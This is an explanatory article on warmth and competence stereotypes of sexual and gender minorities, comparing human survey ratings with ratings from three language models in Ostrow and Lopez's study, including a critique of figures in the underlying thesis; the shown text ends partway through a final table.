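# How Language Models Rate the Competence of Gay, Lesbian, Bisexual and Nonbinary People

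## What warmth and competence ratings measure

Stereotypes are beliefs about the members of a social group, and psychologists often measure them by asking people to rate groups on lists of traits. Much of this work uses two scales, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, sincere and well-intentioned people think a group is, and competence is how capable, confident and independent they think it is. Because both scales record perceptions, a low competence score is evidence about the society the raters live in rather than the group's abilities.

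Researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked people and three of these models about women, men, heterosexual people and four minorities: gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and nonbinary people. They concluded that the four minorities score low on competence, and that bisexual and nonbinary people also score lower on warmth than most other groups.

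Some of these words describe whom a person is attracted to, and others describe gender. Gay men and lesbians are men and women attracted to their own gender, bisexual people are attracted to more than one gender, and heterosexual people are attracted to the other gender. Nonbinary people have a gender that is neither simply man nor simply woman. The categories overlap, since someone can be both nonbinary and bisexual. A rater can also infer gender from the word "lesbian" but not from "bisexual." Ostrow and Lopez left out pansexual, queer and two-spirit people, among others, to keep the list short for their respondents. "Sexual and gender minorities" here means gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and nonbinary people, except where a study includes more groups.

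### Two dimensions and four combinations

The warmth and competence scales are based on the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). They reasoned that someone who meets an unfamiliar group wants to know what its members intend and whether they can carry it out. Warmth ratings measure beliefs about those intentions, and competence ratings measure beliefs about that ability. Fiske and colleagues predicted that many groups would be rated high on one dimension and low on the other, and that the high rating would do little to protect them. For example, someone who believes old people are sweet but helpless has a reason to look after them, but also a reason not to hire them. Before then, psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as plain antipathy, in which a disliked group is rated low on everything.

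Each of the four combinations has its own typical emotion. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map*, added typical behaviours.

| How people see the group | Examples from US surveys | Emotion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class people, Christians | Admiration | Helping and associating |
| Warm, not competent | Elderly people, disabled people | Pity | Helping, but also neglect |
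| Competent, not warm | Rich people, Asian people, Jews | Envy | Associating, but also harassment |
| Neither | Homeless people, welfare recipients | Contempt | Harassment and neglect |

Groups that a society treats as its standard get high ratings for both warmth and competence. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), count heterosexual people among these groups in the United States.

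According to the model, people rate a group as competent when they see its members in prestigious, well-paid jobs, and as low in warmth when they see it as a competitor for resources or power. The link between status and competence has very strong support. Among the students in the 2002 study, the average status and competence scores of 23 groups correlated at .98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging across people smooths out their disagreements and so inflates such figures, but the correlation within each student's own answers still averaged .83. Competition and warmth were less closely linked, with correlations of −.68 across the group averages and only −.22 within individuals. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their average within-person correlations were .81 for status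 and competence and −.29 for competition and warmth in the United States, and .77 and −.17 in samples from abroad.

Correlations can't rule out that people infer a group's status from its supposed traits, rather than the reverse. In an experiment that Cuddy and colleagues describe, students read about an invented ethnic group that would soon immigrate to the United States. When the text said the group had good jobs and education, the students expected Americans to see it as more competent, but not warmer. When the text said the group took power and resources from others, they expected Americans to see it as colder, but not less competent. So perceived status and competition can at least influence which traits people associate with a group, as the model requires.

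The competition questions covered money, power and special breaks. Cuddy and colleagues suspect that competition over values, which they did not measure, may matter more between groups. That seems especially likely for sexual and gender minorities, since public quarrels about them tend to be about morals and family life much more than about who gets which resources.

### From stereotype to treatment

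The BIAS map (short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes") sorts behaviour by whether it helps or harms and by how much deliberate effort it takes. Warmth predicts active behaviour, which takes more effort. People help and defend groups they see as warm, and harass or attack groups they see as cold. Competence predicts passive behaviour, which takes less effort. People go along with groups they think capable, buying from them or working beside them because it is convenient, and ignore or exclude groups they think incapable. In their 2008 review, Cuddy and colleagues list failure to hire a group's members as passive harm, which is one reason competence ratings interest people concerned about employment.

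The 2007 paper by Cuddy and colleagues supports the map with two correlational studies of 616 people, including a representative US sample, and two experiments with 350. The studies measured behavioural tendencies toward groups rather than actual behaviour. Emotions predicted those tendencies more strongly than stereotypes did, and stereotypes usually influenced the tendencies through emotions. A competence score is therefore a rather indirect predictor of behaviour.

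The evidence is least consistent for groups that score low on both warmth and competence. When Fiske and colleagues asked what society feels toward poor people, homeless people and welfare recipients, pity averaged 3.39 on a five-point scale and contempt averaged 2.50, though no other cluster of groups drew as much contempt. In the experiment with the invented immigrants, describing the group as low-status and competitive did not increase contempt. Cuddy and colleagues think respondents may have been reluctant to report such feelings, and they point to surveys and brain-imaging work that fit the theory better. Even so, low scores on both dimensions are not enough to establish that people despise a group.

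### How a score is made

In the rating task, respondents answer questions such as "As viewed by society, how competent are members of this group?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They answer one question for each trait on the list. The researchers average the ratings for the competence traits into one score and those for the warmth traits into another, then average each score across respondents.

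In an invented example, a respondent rates cellists 4 for competent, 2 for confident, 3 for independent, 2 for competitive and 4 for intelligent. The ratings add up to 15, and dividing by five traits gives 3.0. If two other respondents' ratings average 2.6 and 3.4, the cellists' competence score is also 3.0. Now suppose that respondents see drummers as pushy and not very bright. If their average ratings for drummers are 3 for competent, 4 for confident, 2 for independent, 4 for competitive and 2 for intelligent, the drummers' competence score is 3.0 too.

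Those five traits are the competence list from the first study by Fiske and colleagues, and they mix ability with assertiveness, the readiness to push one's own aims. "Intelligent" describes ability, "competitive" and "independent" describe assertiveness, and "confident" leans toward assertiveness too. Ostrow and Lopez used eleven competence words with their models, adding capable, efficient, skillful and able for ability, and assertive and decisive for assertiveness. (Their warmth words included tolerant, sincere, trustworthy, kind and nurturing.) A group can therefore get a low competence score because people think it is timid or dependent, without any judgment about its intelligence, and the average alone doesn't show whether that is the reason.

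The choice of words can affect the ratings. In the first study, groups that respondents saw as competitors for resources also tended to score higher on competence, which the theory had not predicted. Fiske and colleagues traced this to the words "competitive" and "independent". When they dropped both from their second study, the correlation disappeared. Later researchers have used the two words again, and psychologists still disagree about how well such lists measure warmth and competence.

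All the traits are favourable. The 2002 team had tried negative adjectives in earlier work, but respondents did not use them consistently. A low score therefore means that people withheld praise from a group, not that they insulted it. "High" and "low" are also relative to the other groups on the list. In the students' ratings, the cluster of competent but cold groups had an average warmth of 3.12, slightly above the middle of the scale, and it counted as cold because other groups scored higher.

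A group's average rating can fall near the middle even when people rate its subgroups very differently. In early surveys, Black Americans received middling ratings for both warmth and competence, which puzzled the researchers. When they asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, respondents rated the first group as highly competent and the second as low in both warmth and competence. Fiske and colleagues thought a similar mixture of opposed images might explain the middling scores of gay men, but their data could not confirm or rule this out.

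### Asking a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by making that prediction again and again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Models are asked almost the same question as people. The main rating prompt that Ostrow and Lopez used names a trait and a group and asks for society's view on the scale from 1 to 5. It also asks for reasons in three keywords, because models often do better on a task when they explain their answers. The researchers sent the prompt ten times for each trait and each group, because a model picks its words partly by chance and can answer 3 on one run and 4 on the next. They also used a second wording, since small changes of phrasing can shift a model's answers. The spread across the ten runs shows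 how much one model's output varies, so it is not comparable to disagreement among ten people.

Models sometimes give no rating. Ostrow and Lopez count an answer as a refusal if it contains no score or keyword, or only repeats the prompt. Many refusals include an apology and an explanation of why stereotyping is harmful. A model's average therefore describes only the times it answered. In pilot runs, the models often declined to rate groups on negative traits, which gave Ostrow and Lopez a further reason to use only favourable ones.

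### Reporting a stereotype and acting on it

Because these questions include the phrase "as viewed by society", a respondent who gives a group a 2 is reporting a stereotype, not necessarily endorsing it by judging or treating the group's members that way. Fiske and colleagues asked respondents to rate groups by "how you think they are viewed by others", not by their personal beliefs. They hoped to capture stereotypes shared across a culture, and to make it easier for people to give answers they would be embarrassed to present as their own.

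There is some evidence that respondents asked for society's view do report it rather than their own. Fiske and colleagues ran 280 comparisons between the ratings given by White women, White men and members of ethnic minorities, and only 8% showed a difference, as one would expect if everyone was describing the same public image. But the instruction changes the result. *'Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not'*, by Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020), reports three experiments, the largest with 1,221 people, in which some participants gave society's view and others their own. Society's view was more negative, though only on a dimension where the group already stood low. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* describes interviews with 24 people in Slovakia, who voiced more negative stereotypes of Roma when they spoke for the majority. People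 may be kinder than they believe others to be, or only more polite about their own views. Either way, low scores for society's view probably overstate the hostility that respondents would admit to feeling, and Kotzur and colleagues suggest averaging personal opinions instead.

A model's rating is also a report of how society sees a group. The answer that society sees bisexual people as indecisive may well be correct, in which case an answer that it doesn't would be less accurate. The rating does not show how the same model will describe a bisexual character when the prompt doesn't mention society, or how it will rank a bisexual job applicant, so those behaviours need separate tests.

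They also lead to different harms. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for instance when many stories give its members the same sad life. Ostrow and Lopez are concerned with this kind because, they argue, repeating negative stereotypes can reinforce bad treatment. Allocational harm comes from how jobs, loans, housing or other goods are shared out. A direct test would give a model the same application with and without the applicant's identity stated, and compare the decisions. Ostrow and Lopez use the BIAS map to connect representational harm to harassment and neglect, but the map describes how people respond to groups and doesn't predict how a language model will treat a job application.

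## How people rate these groups in surveys

Psychologists who use the stereotype content model often ask people to name the groups they notice in their society, then ask other respondents to rate the groups named most often. Klysing, Lindqvist and Björklund reviewed such surveys in *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Gender and Sexual Orientation* (2021) and found that people named gay men more often than lesbians, and never named bisexual women or men. Most of the evidence is therefore about gay men. Researchers who want ratings of bisexual or nonbinary people have to add them to the list themselves, and few have.

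### Gay men and lesbians

Ratings of gay men vary widely between countries. In the surveys that Klysing and colleagues reviewed, Norwegians rated gay men high on both warmth and competence, while Mexicans rated them low on both. Respondents in Australia, Germany, Italy and the United States gave gay men and lesbians either middling scores or partly gender-reversed ones. In a gender-reversed pattern, gay men's ratings are closer to those of women in general, and lesbians' ratings are closer to those of men.

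A second Norwegian survey gives some reason to doubt that national culture explains the high ratings in the first, which Bye and other colleagues published in 2014. In 2014 and 2015, Bye, Solianik and colleagues asked 191 people how most Norwegians see 42 types of women and men, and they published the results in 2022 as *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across Gender Subgroups*. On a scale from 1 to 5, gay men averaged 3.63 for warmth and 3.07 for competence, and lesbians averaged 3.14 and 3.06. This time gay men counted as warm but not especially competent, along with old men and "soft men". Lesbians were in the middle on both scales.

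The other groups on the list may explain the difference. Gay men scored 3.07 for competence, just above the midpoint of the scale, but the 20 groups of men in the survey averaged about 3.5 because businessmen, leaders and academics scored around 4. Bye and colleagues suggest that respondents can use such groups as anchors for judging the rest. Local people usually supply the list, so the anchors vary by country. Differences between the lists could explain some of the contrast between Norway and Mexico, but nobody has shown how much.

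Later work gives some support to the suspicion that gay men's middling scores combine opposing stereotypes. Klysing and colleagues report that Clausell and Fiske (2005) found very different stereotypes of particular types of gay men, and that Brambilla and colleagues (2011) found the same for lesbians. Klysing and colleagues saw no sign of such a mixture in their own Swedish ratings, but they did not ask about subgroups.

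### Eight groups in Sweden

The Swedish research is the most useful for judging claims about bisexual people, because it states the gender of every group and does not let respondents compare groups. Klysing and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to rate one of eight groups. Two were simply "women" and "men", and the other six were women or men described as heterosexual, homosexual or bisexual. ("Homosexual" was the questionnaire's word.) Respondents rated the group as they believed society sees it. The researchers call warmth "communion" and competence "agency," and their competence traits covered both ability and assertiveness.

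They did this twice in 2019. The first sample was 824 people recruited through Facebook groups, with about a hundred people rating each group. The second was a web panel of 424 people that matched the Swedish population in age, gender and region, with 45 to 57 people rating each group.

| Group | Warmth, Study 1 | Competence, Study 1 | Warmth, Study 2 | Competence, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
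| Women | 3.74 | 2.73 | 3.96 | 3.36 |
| Men | 2.74 | 3.93 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| Heterosexual women | 3.71 | 2.92 | 3.79 | 3.41 |
| Heterosexual men | 2.79 | 3.71 | 3.22 | 3.59 |
| Lesbians | 3.04 | 3.58 | 3.45 | 3.50 |
| Gay men | 3.43 | 2.83 | 3.44 | 3.18 |
| Bisexual women | 3.00 | 3.28 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| Bisexual men | 3.37 | 3.03 | 3.35 | 3.15 |

In Study 1, respondents rated heterosexual women high in warmth and low in competence, and heterosexual men the reverse. The gender pattern was reversed for gay men and lesbians, with lesbians scoring 0.75 higher than gay men on competence and 0.39 lower on warmth.

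The reversal was incomplete for most of the minority groups. Gay men scored about as low as heterosexual women on competence, but they also scored lower on warmth (3.43 compared with 3.71). Bisexual women scored 0.71 below heterosexual women on warmth and only 0.36 above them on competence. Lesbians came closest to a full reversal. Their scores on both scales differed from heterosexual men's by no more than chance would usually produce, though they did differ from the scores for "men" with no orientation stated. Klysing and colleagues conclude that Swedes see these minorities as more androgynous than heterosexual people rather than as copies of the other gender.

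The effect of bisexuality on competence ratings depended on gender. Bisexual women scored higher than heterosexual women (3.28 against 2.92), and bisexual men scored lower than heterosexual men (3.03 against 3.71). Both differences were significant. Warmth ratings were lower for bisexual women and higher for bisexual men than for heterosexual people of the same gender.

Ostrow and Lopez asked about bisexual people without stating a gender, so their results cannot show such a pattern. Averaging the Study 1 means for women and men gives bisexual people a competence score of about 3.16, compared with 3.21 for gay men and lesbians together and 3.32 for heterosexual people. The corresponding warmth averages are 3.19, 3.24 and 3.25. Bisexual people score lowest on both scales, but only slightly, because much larger differences cancel out in the averages. The calculation also assumes that people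 who read "bisexual people" think of women and men equally often. A respondent who pictures a man may give a lower competence rating than one who pictures a woman.

### What changed in the second sample

The result for bisexual women did not replicate in Study 2. They scored 3.20 on competence, which was not significantly lower than heterosexual women's 3.41. Bisexual men again scored significantly lower than heterosexual men, at 3.15 against 3.59. The evidence that people rate bisexual men as less competent than heterosexual men is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rate bisexual women as more competent than heterosexual women, which comes only from the Facebook sample.

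Bisexual women's ratings hardly changed between the two studies, but heterosexual women's competence score rose by 0.49 and heterosexual men's warmth score by 0.43. As the heterosexual groups moved toward the middle, the minorities stood out less. Lesbians were the only minority group whose ratings changed significantly, with their warmth score rising from 3.04 to 3.45. In Study 2, the four minority groups did not differ significantly from each other in warmth or competence.

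Bisexual people again rank last when the ratings are averaged across gender, this time about 0.16 points behind gay men and lesbians on both warmth and competence. The Swedish results therefore give some support to the order that Ostrow and Lopez report. But all the bisexual means in both studies lie between 3.00 and 3.37, at or slightly above the midpoint, and Klysing and colleagues stress that neither bisexual group belongs among the groups people rate low on both dimensions.

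The reason the heterosexual scores changed is uncertain. Klysing and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer through Facebook differ from survey panel members, and the panel was indeed older and had a larger share of men. The panel members had also just sorted words about their group in a reaction-time test, which could have affected their ratings.

### Reaction times

The reaction-time test measures how readily people connect a group with a trait, without asking for their opinion. For example, a respondent whose test was about bisexual women sorted words on a screen by pressing one of two keys. In one round, they pressed one key for synonyms for bisexual women and words for warmth, and the other key for words for coldness. In another round, the synonyms for bisexual women shared a key with the words for coldness instead. Someone who sorts faster in the first round connects bisexual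 women more easily with warmth than with coldness. The score is the difference between the average times in the two rounds, divided by how much the times vary. Each respondent did a second test with words for competence and incompetence.

Most of the differences in the ratings did not appear in how quickly respondents paired groups with traits. They connected "women" with warmth more strongly than they did "men" (0.17 against 0.01, where zero means no difference in speed), but stating a sexual orientation made no significant difference to warmth. Respondents were no faster at pairing bisexual or gay men with competence than with incompetence, but no group differed significantly from any other on competence.

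Klysing and colleagues subtracted each person's warmth score from their competence score. They found that respondents connected men in general more with competence than with warmth, and bisexual men slightly more with warmth. Respondents didn't connect any of the eight groups more with coldness than with warmth, or more with incompetence than with competence.

The test scores were also unrelated to the ratings that the same people gave, with correlations between −.07 and .03. This is less surprising given that people were rating how society sees a group, while the test measured their own associations. Swedes may know a stereotype about gay and bisexual men that they don't hold, but the data can't establish that. People took the test at home, where they may have been distracted, and with about fifty respondents per group, the test could easily miss a modest difference. Klysing and colleagues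 add that nouns such as "lesbian" bring group membership to mind more strongly than phrases such as "homosexual woman", so a test with other labels might give different results.

### Other ratings of bisexual people

Some researchers have found much lower ratings. According to Klysing and colleagues, Mize and Manago's *The Stereotype Content of Sexual Orientation* (2018) found that bisexual women and men formed a cluster relatively low on both warmth and competence. This is the closest human precedent for the result that Ostrow and Lopez report. Koch and colleagues (2016) also found low warmth and low competence when they asked about "bisexuals" without stating a gender. Lesbians and gay men were low on competence too, so bisexual people stood out only on warmth, and only gay men were consistently rated warmer than them. Vaughn and colleagues (2017) found that bisexual men were rated less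 competent than bisexual women, gay men and lesbians, and that the gender pattern was reversed for warmth. Bisexual women and men therefore did not share a cluster, and not every group scored low.

The number of groups each person rated might have affected the results. Vaughn and colleagues had each person rate all the groups, Mize and Manago some of them, and Klysing and colleagues only one. Someone who sees several orientations side by side may think the survey is about orientation and give bisexual women and men similar scores, while someone who rates only bisexual men has no such prompt. Klysing and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not test it by running the same questionnaire both ways, and the studies also come from different countries and years.

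Ratings may also depend on what people imagine when they read "bisexual." Earlier research found that many people doubt bisexuality is a real orientation, and assume that bisexual women are really heterosexual and bisexual men are really gay. The Swedish ratings fit only the assumption about men. Bisexual men scored close to gay men, but bisexual women scored closer to lesbians than to heterosexual women.

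Many people may also have no clear stereotype to report. According to Klysing and colleagues, Zivony and Lobel (2014) found that heterosexual people knew little about the traits that others associate with bisexual men and women. Respondents who don't know what society thinks may choose a number near the middle. Their average would then be about 3, the same as if they firmly believed that society sees bisexual people as moderately competent.

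### Nonbinary people

Before running an experiment on job applications, Dörr, Ball and colleagues (2026) considered three theoretical possibilities for how people rate nonbinary people (*gender.neutral@work.de*). People might credit them with the strengths of both genders and rate them high on warmth and competence. They might place them between women and men, as some surveys have found for gay men and lesbians. Or they might see them as having no gender and apply neither gender's favourable stereotypes. Dörr and colleagues think high ratings on both scales are unlikely, because people see nonbinary people as low in status, which should lower competence ratings, and may see them as a threat to the division between women and men, which should lower warmth ratings.

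The most negative result comes from a Polish study, *Social Perception of Non-Binary Individuals* (Hansen and Żółtak, 2022), in which 130 people, mostly young women, each read two short texts where someone describes an ordinary day. Polish past-tense verbs normally reveal the speaker's gender. One text used masculine or feminine verbs, and the other used an impersonal construction that some nonbinary Poles have adopted, roughly equivalent to "the book got itself read to me". Readers rated how competent, credible and nice the narrator seemed, and how much they would like to go for coffee with them. The four ratings averaged 3.46 for the gendered narrators and 2.57 for the gender-neutral one, a very large difference by the standards of social psychology.

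Later authors cite this experiment as evidence that people see nonbinary people as less warm and less competent, but it supports a narrower claim. Hansen and Żółtak combined warmth and competence in a single score, so the result cannot show which of the two was lower. The texts conveyed gender only through grammar, and 81% of readers did not know the neutral form. When asked to name the narrator of the neutral text, most chose a man's name and only 7% chose a neutral one. Readers also found the neutral text much harder to understand, and once the researchers took this into account, the difference in ratings of the narrators disappeared. Hansen and Żółtak caution that they asked about the text immediately before asking about the narrator, which could have tied the two sets of answers together. Still, readers may have been reacting to unfamiliar Polish grammar as much as to a nonbinary person.

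A German study that also left gender unstated found no difference. Weißflog and Grigoryan (2023), in *Gender categorization beyond the binary*, showed respondents faces with a line about each person's job and style of dress, and asked them to guess whether the person was male, female or nonbinary. In the first of their two studies, the guess did not predict how warm or competent the person seemed. Respondents chose "nonbinary" only 10% of the time and judged more than half of the deliberately ambiguous faces to be male. The study is therefore useful evidence about first impressions of androgynous strangers, but not about what people think of someone they know is nonbinary.

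Three other studies, two of them described by Dörr and colleagues, add to the disagreement. Jacques and colleagues (2022) found that nonbinary people received lower ratings than women on both scales but similar ratings to men. Taylor and Fasoli (2022) found that nonbinary job candidates scored lower on competence, sociability and morality than trans women (women whose recorded sex at birth was male). In a conference poster, *Evaluations of Gender Non-Binary Individuals*, Garcia, Goodfriend and Cunningham (2023) reported that 127 people rated nonbinary people lower in status than cisgender people (those whose gender matches their recorded sex at birth), but no lower in warmth or competence. This result does not quite fit the stereotype content model, which ties competence to status.

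### Where the disagreements come from

Some findings about nonbinary people seem to conflict only because the researchers compared them with different groups. In the study by Jacques and colleagues, nonbinary people's ratings were low compared with women's but unremarkable compared with men's. Taylor and Fasoli's study found low ratings relative to trans women, which does not imply low ratings relative to either of the comparison groups Jacques and colleagues used.

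Ratings also depend on the task. The Polish experiment provides direct but imperfect evidence that unfamiliar grammar contributed to the low scores. Respondents in the Polish and German studies gave their own impressions of an individual, whereas Ostrow and Lopez asked how society sees a group. In the experiments by Kotzur and colleagues, that change of instruction alone altered ratings. Swedish surveys show a similar pattern. When Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues (2019) asked Swedes for their personal views, they rated women and men as equally competent. In Study 1 by Klysing and colleagues, where respondents reported society's view, men scored 1.2 points higher. Klysing and colleagues think the instruction may explain the discrepancy, although the two surveys also differed in other ways.

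The choice of label is a weaker explanation for the disagreements. Matsick and Kruk's *Extending the Social Category Label Effect to Stigmatized Groups* reviews studies in which Americans were less willing to accept "homosexuals" than "gay men and lesbians" in the military, and in which the word "homosexual" increased prejudice among people with authoritarian views. It also cites researchers who found the effect weak and inconsistent. In the paper's own experiments, lesbian and gay people disliked the word, but heterosexual people's reactions barely changed. The Swedish questionnaire's use of "homosexual" could have shifted the scores of gay men and lesbians somewhat, but it cannot account for the disagreements about bisexual or nonbinary people.

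The evidence that stereotypes of these groups differ between countries is mostly indirect. Attitudes to the groups vary around the world, so stereotypes probably do too. The Polish and German studies of nonbinary people have too little in common for a comparison to show how the two countries differ. Within Sweden, heterosexual women's competence score differed by half a point between samples surveyed in the same year with the same rating scales, so a gap of that size between two national surveys is not enough to show a difference between countries.

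Warmth and competence scores may also miss the most distinctive part of nonbinary people's public image. In *Understanding Perceptions of Gender Non-Binary People*, McCarty and Burt (2024) asked 809 cisgender Americans about nonbinary people, with about half giving society's view and the rest their own. According to Dörr and colleagues, the stereotypes they identified include the belief that nonbinary people are mentally ill. A respondent who thinks society holds that belief cannot report it directly on a list of favourable traits.

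## How three language models rated seven groups

Because so few surveys cover bisexual and nonbinary people, Ostrow and Lopez had to collect their own human ratings to compare with a model's. Ostrow first described the work in *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys* (2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, with Lopez as adviser. Ostrow and Lopez published a shorter paper in November 2025 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. The thesis gives the numbers behind the paper's graphs of average ratings.

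### The survey

Ninety-seven people took the survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated all seven groups: women, men, heterosexual people and the four minorities. They also did a selection task and an elicitation task for each group. The survey included three attention checks. Respondents earned £3.50, or about £15.50 an hour.

Ostrow and Lopez required respondents to be fluent in English but did not select them by nationality. They recorded only respondents' age range and gender, so the number who were gay or bisexual is unknown. The sample was young, with 79% between 16 and 35. Women made up 54%, men 43%, and nonbinary people only 2%, or about two people.

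Everyone in the Edinburgh survey saw several orientations side by side, which Klysing and colleagues suspect can change the answers. In that respect, the survey is more like the earlier studies in which bisexual people received low ratings than like the Swedish one.

### The prompts

In August 2024, the researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and LLaMA 2 7B from Meta. They reached GPT and Gemini through the companies' online services. LLaMA is a smaller model that anyone can download, so they ran it themselves.

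With the main rating prompt, Ostrow asked each model about one trait and one group at a time. With 22 traits, seven groups and ten repetitions, this took 1,540 requests per model. In a second prompt, run ten times per group, Ostrow listed all the traits and asked how society views the group. The main prompt came from StereoMap, a set of prompts that Jeoung, Ge and Diesner published in 2023 to test whether models' answers match the stereotypes found in human surveys. Ostrow also tried a few alternative group names, such as "straight" for "heterosexual" and "gender fluid" for "nonbinary", and found negligible differences.

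A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely word, which affects how much its answers vary from run to run. Ostrow and Lopez set the temperature to 0.9 for GPT and Gemini, whose ratings barely changed at other values. They used 0.6 for LLaMA because higher settings produced text unrelated to the question, some of it in other languages.

Gemini often refused the main prompt, so the researchers ran alternative rating prompts twenty times per group. As a result, Gemini's averages depend more on prompts that listed all the traits together. That may account for some of the differences between Gemini and the other two models, since both people and models can respond differently to traits in a list.

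Gemini also has adjustable filters that block text about harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous activities. At their default settings, the filters caused errors even though the prompts contained no abuse. Ostrow and Lopez report that Gemini refused about a third of their prompts in both the survey and the writing experiments, whereas the thesis gives that figure only for the writing. Ostrow turned off the harassment and hate-speech filters for the ratings. The ratings differed little with the filters on or off, so the change mostly affected the number of answers.

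### Refusals

Even with the filters off, Gemini and LLaMA often refused to give a rating, while GPT never did. LLaMA refused least often on questions about a single trait, which were the questions Gemini refused most often.

Ostrow found no tendency for the two models to refuse more often when the stereotype was more negative. Both refused least often for men and most often for heterosexual people, two groups with high competence ratings. They also often refused for lesbians and nonbinary people, but bisexual people had the second-lowest refusal rate despite their low ratings.

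The refusals could still distort the averages. If a model rated bisexual people on "confident" but refused to rate them on "decisive", where the stereotype is worse, their average would be too high and would not cover the same traits as another group's average. This problem can't affect GPT's ratings, so they are the easiest to interpret.

### What a rating of 2 might mean

Ostrow prints one GPT answer to show the usual format, a rating of 2 for "homosexual groups" followed by the three keywords "tolerance", "acceptance" and "lack of understanding". The explanations are about how far society accepts gay people and contain almost nothing about what gay people are supposedly like.

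The example leaves out the trait being rated, so it is hard to tell how far the answer strayed from the question. But if GPT often reasoned like this, some of its low scores would measure how much prejudice it associates with a group rather than a belief that the group is cold or incapable. The two usually go together, so they are hard to separate in an average. A 2 for "competent" might come from a model that has learned that nonbinary people face discrimination, or from a person who has heard people call them confused. One printed answer can't show how common this was. The prompt already asked for explanations, so reading them for a sample of low ratings would help settle the question.

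### Competence

Human raters and all three models gave bisexual and nonbinary people the two lowest competence ratings among the four minority groups. The table gives every group's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, ordered by the human ratings.

| Competence | People | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | 2.27 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| Women | 2.62 | 3.23 | 2.85 | 3.26 |
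| Bisexual people | 2.82 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| Gay men | 2.98 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Lesbians | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.19 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.72 | 3.76 | 3.50 | 3.55 |
| Men | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.55 |

Human raters, GPT and Gemini all rated nonbinary people lowest in competence among the four minorities, followed in ascending order by bisexual people, gay men and lesbians. LLaMA's order was the same except that it rated bisexual people 0.01 below nonbinary people.

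Women's rank varied much more. Human respondents rated women below bisexual people, and Gemini rated them below every other group, but GPT and LLaMA rated them above all four minorities. So bisexual people were in the bottom two of the seven groups for GPT and LLaMA, and third from the bottom for human respondents and Gemini.

The models also rated nonbinary and bisexual people more similarly than the respondents did. Respondents rated nonbinary people 0.55 lower than bisexual people on competence. The difference was 0.14 for GPT, 0.04 for Gemini and nearly zero for LLaMA. Grouping "bisexual and nonbinary people" together as ranking last therefore fits the models' ratings, but in the human ratings nonbinary people were well below the other groups, while bisexual people were close to gay men.

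LLaMA's competence ratings vary least between groups. Its highest and lowest averages are 0.51 apart, compared with 1.06 for GPT, 1.07 for Gemini and 1.68 for people. Rankings don't show the size of these gaps, so last place reflects a smaller difference in LLaMA's ratings than in people's.

### Warmth

The warmth ratings agree less.

| Warmth | People | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
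| Men | 2.13 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 | 3.04 | 3.51 | 3.18 |
| Lesbians | 2.64 | 3.46 | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| Bisexual people | 2.88 | 3.27 | 3.51 | 3.18 |
| Gay men | 3.10 | 3.42 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.24 | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| Women | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 3.65 |

Men have the lowest warmth rating in every column and women the highest. Among the four minorities, bisexual and nonbinary people have the two lowest warmth ratings only for GPT and LLaMA. Human respondents rate lesbians below bisexual people and almost the same as nonbinary people. Gemini reverses the expected order, rating bisexual and nonbinary people as warmer than gay men, lesbians, heterosexual people and men.

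The thesis contains two conflicting values for GPT's average warmth rating of nonbinary people, 3.04 and 3.51. Ostrow lists 3.04 in a table of the models' averages. Another table lists the human averages and the amount by which each model differs from them, and adding its difference of 0.91 to the human average gives 3.51. Elsewhere, the two tables mostly agree to within a hundredth or two.

The lower figure, 3.04, is almost certainly right. Gemini's average for the same group is 3.51, so Ostrow probably entered Gemini's difference in GPT's row. The lower figure also fits the discussion in the thesis, which says that GPT's ratings exceeded people's by more on warmth than on competence for every group except women and nonbinary people. An average of 3.51 would contradict that statement, whereas 3.04 puts GPT above the human rating of nonbinary people by 0.44 on warmth and 0.57 on competence.

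A warmth score of 3.51 would rank nonbinary people second in warmth among the groups GPT rated. GPT's ratings would then contradict the claim that nonbinary people rank low on warmth, instead of supporting it.

The table of differences also has mistakes in its figures for heterosexual people. Gemini rated them 0.28 less warm than people did, but the table gives the difference as +0.28. It gives LLaMA's as +0.03 when it should be −0.01. Ostrow concludes that the models were less favourable than people only on the competence of men and heterosexual people, but this overlooks Gemini's lower warmth rating for heterosexual people.

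The general conclusion that the models gave higher scores than people still holds. Averaged over the seven groups, each model's warmth score is 0.40 to 0.47 higher than the human score, and its competence score is 0.12 to 0.22 higher.

### Are bisexual and nonbinary people last on both?

The claim that bisexual and nonbinary people have the lowest ratings on both warmth and competence is false across all seven groups, because human raters and all three models rated men lowest on warmth. Among the four minority groups alone, the claim is true for GPT and LLaMA. For human raters, it is true of nonbinary people but not bisexual people. For Gemini, it is false on warmth for both groups.

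| Is the group among the lowest two of the four minorities? | People | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people, competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bisexual people, competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonbinary people, warmth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
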